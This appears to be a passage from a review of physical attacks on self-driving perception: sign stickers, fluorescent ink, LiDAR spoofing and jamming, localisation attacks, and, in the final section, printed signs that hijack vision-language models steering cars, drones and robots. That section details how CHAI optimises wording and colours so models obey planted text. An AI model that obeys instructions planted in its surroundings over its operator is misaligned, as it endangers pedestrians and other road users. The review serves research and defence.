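Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla preferred to brake for anything that looked like an obstacle, even when radar and ultrasonic sensors found nothing. They built a countermeasure from four small networks that judge an object's light, context, surface and depth. It caught 99.4% of phantoms in their test without a false alarm. The experiments are still among the few in which a false picture changed how a real car moved, but the cars and their software are now at least six years old.

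### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on production cars. They borrowed or rented four vehicles. By agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that these were four of the following five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

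The team concentrated on hiding attacks. It chose the three published methods that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world: RP2 from Eykholt's group, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. They used two openly available detectors to calculate the patterns and hoped these would transfer to the cars, whose software is secret. Three methods, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each one in three drives at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons.

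An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

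Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The method with the best published record failed in every test, although its inventors had reported fooling one unnamed commercial vehicle. A method's results on academic models were therefore a poor guide to whether it would work on any particular car.

With only three runs per test, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may involve attacks that work occasionally. But 84 failed runs make it very unlikely that these attacks often work on such cars under these conditions. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every model sold by each of the five brands.

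### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds after it disappears, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

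This design suits the purpose of the signs. A new speed limit applies only after the car has passed the sign, which is when the three cars that read speed limits displayed them. A stop sign still matters until the car reaches it, even if a lorry blocks the view on the way.

Memory makes a real sign much harder to hide and a false one easier to plant, because a single second of recognition can be enough for the car to store a sign. But memory can't explain all the results, since the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that was fooled twice had it.

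### One frame or the whole approach

Researchers usually report the share of frames in which an attack works, but a driver meets the sign once. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 80% of frames, and the car stores the sign if it recognises it in any one of five successive frames. If the frames are independent, the attack hides the sign throughout with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

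If the frames are fully correlated, so that the attack works in all five or in none, the probability is 80%. Real frames are partly correlated, because neighbouring pictures look alike but distance and glare change during the approach. A per-frame average can also hide an attack's complete failure. If an attack always works in the first half of the approach and never in the second, its per-frame rate is 50%, but a car with memory will always recognise the sign.

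An attack's success also depends on how the car's software combines results from several frames. If the car took a majority vote instead of storing any detection, the same attack on five independent frames would succeed 94% of the time. However, storing any detection makes it easier to fool the car with a false sign. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign in only 20% of independent frames would produce at least one detection in five frames 67% of the time.

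Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack works with probability f in each stretch, then

hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ, and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The full versions allow f to vary with distance. The team applied them to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding methods on six academic models that the patterns had not been designed for. The average success rate was 39.1% when counted by frame, but 12.6% when counted by whole approach. SIB's hiding attack came out at 12.4% and its appearing attack at 64.2%, though the hiding attack had looked better frame by frame. These figures were calculated by treating the stretches as independent, not measured on cars.

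The formula also shows a weakness in the team's road test. For example, a sign might be visible from 50 metres, the car might need one second to store it, and an attack might hide it in 80% of those seconds. At 5 miles an hour, the approach takes about 22 seconds and the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. At 30 miles an hour, it takes about four seconds and the attack succeeds 41% of the time. The team had to drive slowly for safety, but this probably made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a normal road.

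### False signs on two production cars

In November 2025, a group that included two of the same researchers published *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an appearing attack called DiffSign. They used an image generator to make posters that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a detector identifies as a road sign. They placed posters in front of two production cars or off to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. The posters were meant to make one car display a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour and the other a "children crossing" sign. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, and the false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

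This is consistent with the 6.67% from the earlier test. The attack was newer and the cars may have been different. Most importantly, the attack aimed to add a sign rather than hide one, so it had to fool a car with memory only briefly. The researchers cleared that memory between runs by driving away from the site.

Ten runs can show that an attack is repeatable, but even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 69% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level. The runs also used the same car and poster on the same sunny afternoon, so more runs like them would not show how the attack performs in rain or on another make of car. In separate outdoor tests on an openly available AI model, the stop-sign poster worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night.

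The posters were less conspicuous than older ones but still noticeable. Of 121 people asked, 21% thought the image contained a real sign, and 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life.

### Fluorescent ink and a Tesla's dashcam

Yuan and colleagues marked road signs with fluorescent ink, which is nearly transparent until lit by an ultraviolet lamp. An attacker could leave a sign looking normal and switch the attack on for one car. The paper reports success rates above 98% in dim light, and its photographs show a Tesla Model Y facing the sign.

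Yuan and colleagues used the Tesla only to record video of the sign with its dashcam. They then fed the frames to openly available models on a computer, so the results don't show whether the car's own software would have misread the sign. They state that they tested components, not the whole vehicle.

The attack also works less well in bright light. Against one detector, hiding a sign worked in 91.59% of frames at 200 lux, about the level of a lit room, but in only 31.48% at 3,000 lux. Wang and colleagues' sunny car park was at least eight times brighter than 3,000 lux. Success also fell with speed. Making a false sign appear worked in 98% of frames when the car was stationary and 83% at 15 kilometres an hour, which is slower than most traffic.

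### A wrong symbol and a dangerous manoeuvre

In both tests on recent production cars, successful attacks made a display omit a symbol or show a false one. That can mislead a driver who relies on the display, but the driver can still see the road. The danger is greater if the car automatically adjusts its speed to the signs it detects. A false limit of 5 kilometres an hour on a motorway could then cause a rear-end collision.

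Ma and colleagues tested this step only in simulation. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while posters made with older methods never did. Those posters fooled the detector only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

A misread sign may have no effect, even in a car that drives itself. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried parts of a pattern that together looked like a stop sign to a detector. In several tests the pattern often fooled the detector, but the vehicle still did not stop. However, attackers can design for the whole vehicle. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that accounting for the car's motion and the sign's apparent size raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70%.

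Patterns can also cause errors other than misread signs. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described black and white stripes that make a camera system misjudge how far away an obstacle is.

### Defences and map data

Filters that look for suspicious patches face the same trade-off as liveness detectors. A filter called NutNet cut the success rate of the DiffSign attack to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still worked 83% of the time.

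A certified defence instead guarantees mathematically that no patch up to a given size could have changed the model's answer. It does this by covering parts of the picture with pairs of masks and checking that the answer stays the same. This is difficult with road signs, because a mask large enough to cover a sticker can also cover the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained models on masked signs and raised the share of test images with a guarantee from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%, which still leaves at least 40% without one.

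Other defences have had small physical tests. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four models read photographs of a real speed-limit sign with stickers on it. They were right in 12 of 16 cases with the paper's new training method and 6 of 16 without it. The paper did not test an attack adapted to the defence.

Yuan and colleagues propose detailed maps as a defence, because signs rarely move and a sticker cannot change a map. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can slow down even if its camera misses the sign. It can also treat a limit of 5 kilometres an hour on a motorway as suspect. But a map may be out of date, and a car that ignored every unmapped sign would miss the temporary limits at roadworks.

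Maps probably did not affect the test on four cars, since no map would show signs placed on a car park roof for an afternoon. Wang and colleagues also checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system used anything besides the camera.

### On public roads

There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone using a calculated pattern on a road sign to cause a crash. The closest recent incident involved no such pattern. In Denver in autumn 2026, a man repeatedly stopped driverless Waymo taxis by pulling in front of them, then trapped them with ordinary traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that the company put its losses at about $2,000 and that prosecutors did not bring charges. The cars had recognised the cones correctly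 and, as programmed, did not drive past them.

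## False laser echoes and the path from sensor error to collision

Many driverless cars and robots rely on LiDAR to measure how far away things are. An attacker at the roadside can use another laser to add false reflections to what the sensor receives, or to drown out the real ones. In 2025 researchers used this method to hide a pedestrian from the LiDAR on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. None of the studies below has shown the whole sequence from laser to collision at that speed.

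### How an echo becomes a distance

A LiDAR fires a short infrared pulse and measures the time t until the reflection returns. Light travels at a speed c of about 300,000 kilometres a second and covers the distance twice, so the object is at distance

d = c·t / 2

An echo that arrives after 300 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means the object is 45 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver 100 nanoseconds before the real echo, the sensor reports 30 metres, which is 15 metres too near. A timing error of 7 nanoseconds moves the false object by about a metre, so the attacker must time the pulse precisely.

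The sensor repeats the measurement in thousands of directions, typically ten times a second, and produces a cloud of points. A detector then draws a three-dimensional box around each group of points shaped like a vehicle or a person.

In each direction, the sensor normally keeps only the strongest pulse it receives. An attacker has an advantage because the attacking laser shines straight into the receiver, while a real echo has scattered off an object and lost most of its strength.

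### Adding points to make a false obstacle

An attacker can record the sensor's pulses and send them back, but a pulse he returns after receiving it arrives too late to look like an echo from an object nearer to the car than he is. To place a false obstacle between himself and the car, he has to predict the sensor's next pulse, so he needs to know its scanning pattern and where it is pointing at that moment.

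Older sensors scan in a fixed pattern, so an attacker can predict the scan. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports stable control of at most 200 false points on one such sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on a private road by projecting a false wall in front of an older LiDAR on a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour. The wall averaged about 250 points at 50 to 60 metres ahead and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 metres. The car's braking distance at that speed is about 20 metres, so software that treated the wall as real would have to brake hard.

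Many newer sensors randomly vary the time between pulses, so attackers can't time false echoes to appear at chosen distances. Takami Sato said of an earlier study that injecting a chosen pattern "works only on first-generation LiDAR systems", according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. In the same study, researchers still concealed five cars from newer sensors.

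### Removing points to hide a real one

If the attacker can predict the pulses, he can move an object's points very far away or so close that the sensor discards them. He can also flood the receiver with rapid pulses, which requires no prediction. The sensor then records random distances wherever these pulses overpower the real echoes, and the object's shape is lost. Random timing doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on when each pulse leaves the sensor.

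Some newer sensors also use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, vary the gap within each pair, and accept only echoes with the right gap. A flood can still match the gap by chance. If the sensor tolerates an error of T₁ and the attacker's pulses come T₂ apart, Sato and colleagues put the chance of a match at

T₁ / T₂, or 1 if T₁ is larger

If the tolerance is a tenth of the attacker's interval, about one false echo in ten gets through. In stationary tests on two sensors with fingerprinting, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points. Concentrating the flood on the moments when the sensor faced the target removed 96% of the points on one sensor and 100% on the other.

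Manufacturers could use stricter or longer codes, but longer codes need more laser light, and eye safety restricts how much a LiDAR can emit. They introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and protection against attackers was a side effect.

Aiming the laser is harder than flooding the sensor, because the beam has to stay on a small sensor on a moving car. An error of one degree shifts the beam by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. In earlier tests, approaching vehicles had travelled at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. Sato and colleagues started aiming when the car was 110 metres away. They used a straight, flat road and knew the height of the sensor, so their equipment had to turn only from side to side.

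A person drove the car past a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. The table shows the results at 60 kilometres an hour and how often the detector found the pedestrian when there was no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack succeeded | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Hesai AT128, with fingerprinting: attack succeeded | Hesai AT128: detected without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
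| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The Livox results are strong evidence because the detector reliably found the pedestrian at close range until the attack began. Suppose a car first detects someone in its path at 20 metres and takes half a second to react. It travels more than 8 metres before braking and is still moving at about 39 kilometres an hour when it reaches the person.

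The results for the sensor with fingerprinting are less clear. Within 40 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so it is hard to tell what effect the laser had at that range. Beyond 50 metres the attack clearly worked, but at that distance a car still has time to brake if the detector picks up the pedestrian again.

### Recovering a jammed scene

Flooding is also called jamming, especially when it blinds a large part of the sensor's view. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware inside LiDAR sensors, describes jamming as simple to carry out but usually easy to detect, because the density of points changes abruptly. The effect ends when the interference does, but until then the sensor can't detect the vehicle ahead, even if the car's software has detected the jamming.

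Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, tried to recover what a LiDAR misses during jamming. For each direction, a LiDAR briefly stores a waveform, which is a record of all the light it received over time, and then keeps only the strongest peak. During jamming, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the waveform often still contains the real echo as a weaker peak.

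Many modern sensors fire several lasers at once, which gives another way to tell false echoes from real ones. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern in every receiver, while real echoes differ depending on what each laser hit. The team trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to find and erase the attacker's pulses. The sensor can then take the strongest remaining peak.

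In simulated jamming of recorded drives, the network restored 83% to 90% of points to within half a metre of their true distance when at least four lasers fired together. With a single laser, it restored 68% in one set of recordings and 73% in the other. Subtracting the average signal from all receivers recovered at most 46%, because some attack pulses remained and some real echoes became weaker.

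The team then jammed a real sensor. PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour. This is impressive for a network trained only on simulated attacks, but it still missed about one hidden vehicle in four on the road. The team had no jamming-free recordings of the drives for comparison, so some of the missed vehicles may have been hard to detect even without jamming.

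The method also needs access to the waveform, which ordinary LiDARs don't provide. Yoshida and colleagues worked with a manufacturer to build a sensor that provides it, with 96 lasers firing together. They measured the network's speed on a top-end graphics processor. Owners of existing vehicles therefore could not add the method through a software update alone.

### Making a vehicle lose its place

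A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out where it is. Software compares each new scan with the previous one, or with a map, and looks for the movement that best lines them up. It chooses a rotation R and a shift s to minimise

the sum of wᵢ · |R·pᵢ + s − qᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point in one scan, qᵢ is its presumed match in the other, and wᵢ is the software's confidence in that match.

Leave out rotation and give every pair equal weight, and the best shift is just the average of what the pairs suggest. Suppose the car has moved one metre. Seventy genuine pairs suggest a movement of one metre, but 30 pairs belong to a false wall that stays at a fixed distance from the sensor, which suggests no movement at all. The software concludes that the car has moved 0.7 metres. An error of 0.29 metres can be enough to leave the lane on an ordinary road, and 0.74 metres on a motorway, according to an estimate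 that Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) cite in *D-SLAMSpoof*. (SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping.)

Real positioning software is harder to fool because it discards pairs that lie too far apart and because buildings and street furniture supply many good ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable the matching is at each place and describes the first real attack on a LiDAR robot's positioning over a long journey. But these earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive features.

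D-SLAMSpoof extends these attacks to cities and interiors. It uses a flat or corner-shaped false wall, so that the false pairs all push the estimate in a similar direction. It also moves the wall continually towards or away from the vehicle. The attack was strongest when the wall moved almost as far between scans as it could before the software rejected the false pairs.

Nagata and colleagues simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three recorded routes. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least three metres. On average, the moving wall succeeded 87.2% of the time and a stationary wall succeeded 22.8% of the time. Three positioning programs failed, including two that already combine LiDAR with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

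The team also attacked a real sensor indoors, again the VLP-16, and reported a success rate of nearly 100%. That figure comes from running the software 100 times on each recording with different random starting conditions, not from 100 separate laser attacks. Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective on newer sensors with random timing or fingerprinting.

The ISD-SLAM defence checks the LiDAR's estimate against the inertial sensors instead of blending the two, because a laser can't change what an accelerometer measures. If the two differ too much in direction or speed, the vehicle navigates by inertial sensors alone and restarts the LiDAR matching after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors. The share of correct alarms would be lower in everyday driving, where attacks are rare.

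Inertial navigation also becomes less accurate with time. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds, so the defence is best suited to short attacks. The team found it hard to choose good settings without knowing the route in advance.

Random timing and fingerprinting would not help against an attack that uses no laser. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered selected roadside objects with material that absorbs infrared light. The attacker needs to know the route and have a copy of the positioning software to work out which objects the software depends on most. Hiding these objects made three matching networks less accurate on recorded drives and caused noticeable drift in Autoware, an open-source driving system. A physical test with the material reproduced the loss of accuracy.

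### Better detectors believe more false cars

Detectors differ in how they respond to false or missing points. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine of them on simulated attacks. The benchmark uses 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's public dataset. The attacks switch on and off every 3.2 seconds.

The team simulated injection by copying the LiDAR points of real cars into other scenes and calculating which points would be visible from the sensor. It simulated removal by deleting points around a real vehicle, using rates that Sato's team had measured on the Hesai AT128. An injection succeeded if the detector drew a closely fitting box around the false car, and a removal succeeded if it drew no such box around the real vehicle.

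The table gives each detector's ordinary benchmark score, where higher is better, and the success rates of two attacks. One attack injected fake cars, made of 500 to 1,000 points, that seemed to be parked at a fixed spot. The other deleted 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector.

| Detector | Input | Ordinary score | False car accepted | Real car missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint | One scan | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
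| LoGoNet | One scan and camera | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | One scan, in parts | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | One scan | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | One scan | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that scored higher on ordinary tests tended to miss fewer real cars but accept more false ones. When the attack deleted every point in a 20-degree sector, all nine detectors missed the car at least 94% of the time.

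Using several scans helps less than expected, because detectors give the most weight to the newest one. Four-scan CenterPoint missed about 47% of targets when only the latest scan was corrupted, and about 15% when only the latest scan was clean.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes detectors accept false cars. Developers paste the points of extra vehicles into training scenes to provide more examples, and an injected car looks much like a pasted one. To test this explanation, the team gave PHiM a memory of which spaces had been occupied. PHiM then missed slightly fewer real cars but accepted more false ones in most settings. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test it more directly.

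The benchmark did not use laser equipment or Waymo's driving software, so its percentages don't measure how often an attack on a Waymo taxi would work. It is more useful for comparing detectors, and it gives developers a reason to test for false objects before assuming a higher score means a safer car.

### From a false car to hard braking

In their survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced how a false detection of a car ahead could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. The table follows that example and adds the last condition needed for a collision.

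| Stage | What must happen | What can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | False points appear in the right place | Random timing, poor aim |
| Detection | The detector draws a box around them | Too few points for a convincing car |
| Fusion | The LiDAR outweighs the other sensors | A camera showing an empty road |
| Tracking | The car appears in enough successive scans | Gaps in the attack |
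| Prediction | Its path seems to meet the vehicle's | Erratic or implausible movement |
| Planning | The conflict looks close enough for hard braking | A false car that is too far away |
| Control | The vehicle brakes and someone behind can't stop | A sufficient gap |

A vehicle normally brakes hard only for a nearby obstacle, but nearby objects reflect many laser points and are difficult to imitate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider false objects closer than 5 metres particularly hard to create against modern sensors and robust detectors. An attacker might instead create a false car farther away that appears to be moving into the vehicle's path. Prediction software could then forecast an imminent collision, but the false movement would have to stay consistent from scan to scan.

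Fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is often the largest obstacle to an attack on a single sensor, yet only four of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or positioning were tested against it. But fusion doesn't guarantee safety. In ATLAS, LoGoNet received an unaltered camera image and still detected 37% of the false cars in the table as real.

Details of the driving software can also stop an attack. Baidu's open-source system Apollo smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for those moving too slowly. It also relies mainly on lane information unless the object is close and the road has no clear markings. An attack that targets only a prediction network may therefore have no effect on a vehicle running Apollo.

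Even when false echoes make a car detect a vehicle that isn't there, this leads to a collision only in certain traffic. If two vehicles brake equally hard from 60 kilometres an hour, a following driver who takes one second to react needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid hitting the car in front.

Hiding a real obstacle leads to a collision more directly than faking one, but the attack has to last longer. Tracking software can keep track of an object through a few missed scans, much as production cars store road signs they have detected. The attacker must therefore keep the obstacle hidden from every sensor that could trigger the brakes until the car is too close to stop.

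Later stages can also make a small error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this by inserting errors into recorded drives. When a nearby car's label switched to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the system stopped predicting its path. Delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a combined camera and LiDAR detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A position error of less than a metre made the software predict that a different car would accelerate towards the vehicle. The team chose these errors and did not produce them with a physical attack.

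### A complete attack at walking pace

Sato and colleagues came closest to demonstrating the full sequence from sensor error to collision. They attacked a small development vehicle that ran Autoware and used an older LiDAR. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When a laser hid the car from the LiDAR, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 kilometres an hour. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 kilometres an hour and stay stopped until the attack ended.

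These tests show that a laser can change how a self-driving vehicle moves. But the vehicle was slow and detected obstacles with a simple LiDAR-based method, so the attack did not have to fool a camera too. In the 60-kilometre-an-hour tests, a human drove and the team examined only the sensor data. Sato and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on faster self-driving vehicles, but they acknowledge that companies may have their own defences. They notified several companies before publishing. None of the studies described here reports an attack in ordinary traffic.

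They also recommend that vehicles watch for the random scatter of points that flooding produces, and slow down when they find it. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car needs about a quarter of the braking distance it needs at 60, so the attacker would have to keep the obstacle hidden until the car was about 5 metres away.

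## Vehicles and robots steered by vision-language models

Stickers on road signs and false laser echoes make a vehicle misjudge what is in front of it. A vision-language model can perceive the scene correctly and still send the vehicle the wrong way, because it may obey text that someone has placed in the scene. Engineers now use these models in cars, drones and robot arms, so a printed sign can manipulate a machine in the street, just as text in a poisoned calendar invitation manipulated Gemini.

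### Rare situations and spoken goals

Conventional driving software recognises what its developers anticipated. It may have no category for a road worker holding a handwritten sign that tells drivers to turn round, and developers can't collect training examples of every odd scene. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites online videos of self-driving cars struggling with workers who direct traffic by holding up signs. A vision-language model trained on a large part of the web may understand such a sign without having been trained on that scene.

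These models also let people give a machine a goal in ordinary language. CloudTrack, a research system for drones, accepts a request such as "find a red Ford Mustang". One network marks every car in view, and a vision-language model decides which one fits the description, so nobody has to train a detector specifically for Mustangs.

In many such systems, the model writes a short command and conventional control software carries it out. In DriveLM, a research system for cars, the model receives six pictures from cameras around the vehicle. It answers a series of questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and then outputs an action, such as "brake".

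### Where the sign meets the prompt

Burbano and colleagues write the structure of a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

The vision encoder f_v converts the camera image I into embeddings, and f_t does the same for the words of the operator's prompt p. The language model f_l combines both sets of embeddings and generates the output y.

The image and text embeddings have to lie in one shared space so that the language model can connect the words "red car" with a red shape in the picture. The word "stop" on a board can therefore have much the same meaning to the model as the word "stop" in the operator's prompt. The model needs that meaning to understand road signs. As with text assistants, training can make the model favour the operator's words but doesn't guarantee that it will.

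If a simple sign classifier knows 17 types of sign, a written order can at worst make it report the wrong one of those 17. A vision-language model is more vulnerable to written orders because it can respond to any sentence it can read.

### How CHAI searches for a sign

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for designing signs that a vision-language model will follow. The attacker puts a sign or a removable screen where the camera will see it and never touches the vehicle or its software. In this black-box attack, the attacker can send pictures to the same model beforehand and read its answers, and also knows the vehicle's task and the exact prompt its developers gave the model. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documents. Keeping the prompt secret would make the attack harder.

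The attacker can't know exactly which picture the camera will take, so the sign has to work in many. The search looks for the wording and appearance π that maximise

the number of pictures Iᵢ for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = the attacker's command

where f is the whole model and g inserts the sign into the picture. This matters in practice. When the team designed a separate sign for each picture of a drone landing, the signs worked in 84% of those pictures but only 48% of new ones. A sign designed for many pictures at once worked in 73% and 71%.

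The letters and background of a sign can each have any of 16.8 million colours, so even ten phrases allow about 2,800 trillion possible signs. CHAI therefore searches in two stages. In the first, another language model generates short phrases, receives feedback on which ones the target followed, and generates different ones. This produces a list of about ten phrases.

The second stage chooses the phrase and the colours together. The software tries a random batch of signs, keeps those that worked best and makes the next batch mostly similar to them. For example, if seven of the ten best signs used the same phrase, about 70% of the next batch would use it. After several rounds, most of the signs use one of a few combinations that work.

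### Why "Proceed" fails in one colour

The colours of a sign can determine whether an attack works. In one test, GPT-4o was choosing actions for a car while pedestrians crossed in front of it. It correctly chose to stop when someone held up a sign saying "Proceed", but chose to proceed when the same word was shown in different colours.

The team measured the effects of phrase and colour separately. When GPT-4o chose a rooftop for a drone, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6% of the time. Well-chosen phrases worked 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in optimised colours. In the tracking task, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 87% of the time, so optimising the colours added little.

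According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, nobody knows exactly why colour matters so much. A new colour changes the sign's embedding even when a person reads the same word, so choosing the colour resembles searching for an adversarial example.

The model also followed signs written in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which many passers-by would not understand.

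### How often the signs worked

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. They report headline success rates of 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for drone landing. The tracking figure is slightly doubtful because the paper's results table gives 92.0% and 92.5%.

The table below shows the results of a better test, on pictures the team had not used to design the signs. It also shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer when there was no sign.

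| Task | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: with sign | InternVL: no sign | InternVL: with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

The results for GPT-4o are strong because the model almost never made these mistakes without a sign. InternVL was less reliable. In driving, it gave the attacker's command in a third of the pictures that had no sign, so the sign caused only about 18 percentage points of the 51% rate at which it gave that command. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading of text.

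Most of these tests used single pictures, but the researchers also flew a simulated drone through a whole landing. The drone always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the roof with debris, and then it chose that roof in 92% of flights.

Another test used a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second robot blocking its path. The model had to select "stop" or "continue" for the car. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly selected "continue" in 4% of cases. A printed sign on the second robot raised this to 88%, and a sign beside it raised it to 93%. The rates for InternVL were 17% without a sign, 54% with a sign on the robot and 42% with a sign beside it. These percentages measure wrong choices on photographs taken from the car's camera in different positions and light, not collisions.

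GPT-4o's written explanations show that it recognised the other robot and the risk of a collision if it moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

A readable sign was also much more effective than a calculated but meaningless pattern. Against LLaVA, another open model, a pattern covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in 10% of landing tests, and one covering 64% succeeded in only 40%.

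### Defences that CHAI's authors discuss

Burbano and colleagues consider several defences but did not test any. A filter could check the picture or the model's output for instructions. Developers could train the model to treat written instructions as untrusted. A certified defence, like those against stickers on road signs, might also be possible.

Removing all text from the picture would stop the attack, but it would also stop the model from reading a road worker's sign, which is one reason for using such a model. Accepting only authenticated instructions could work at home, where a robot might obey only members of the household, but it is impractical in a street, where a stranger may have a good reason to signal a car to stop. The team concludes that the vehicle has to assess whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. That aim is reasonable, but it does not specify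 how the vehicle would make the assessment.

### A sign written without knowing the question

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) described an attacker who knows less. This attacker knows the system's name but not what its user has asked, and cannot send anything to the system.

The researchers told four models that they were called Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture. All four ignored text in the picture that ordered someone called Bob to answer "No", but obeyed the same order when it addressed Nova. Two obeyed it when it named nobody.

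For the full attack, a language model wrote 100 candidate messages. The researchers inserted each one into simulated scenes and chose the message that an openly available model could read most reliably. They used CLIP, the network that places pictures and text in one space, to predict which part of a scene would attract a model's attention. They then placed the message there on an ordinary object, such as a paper bag.

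Researchers tested ten models in simulated streets and buildings on answering questions, planning tasks and navigating. The attacks' success rates varied widely, reaching 98%. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the message in only 16% to 35% of tests, and the researchers think this may be because it is worse at reading text in pictures.

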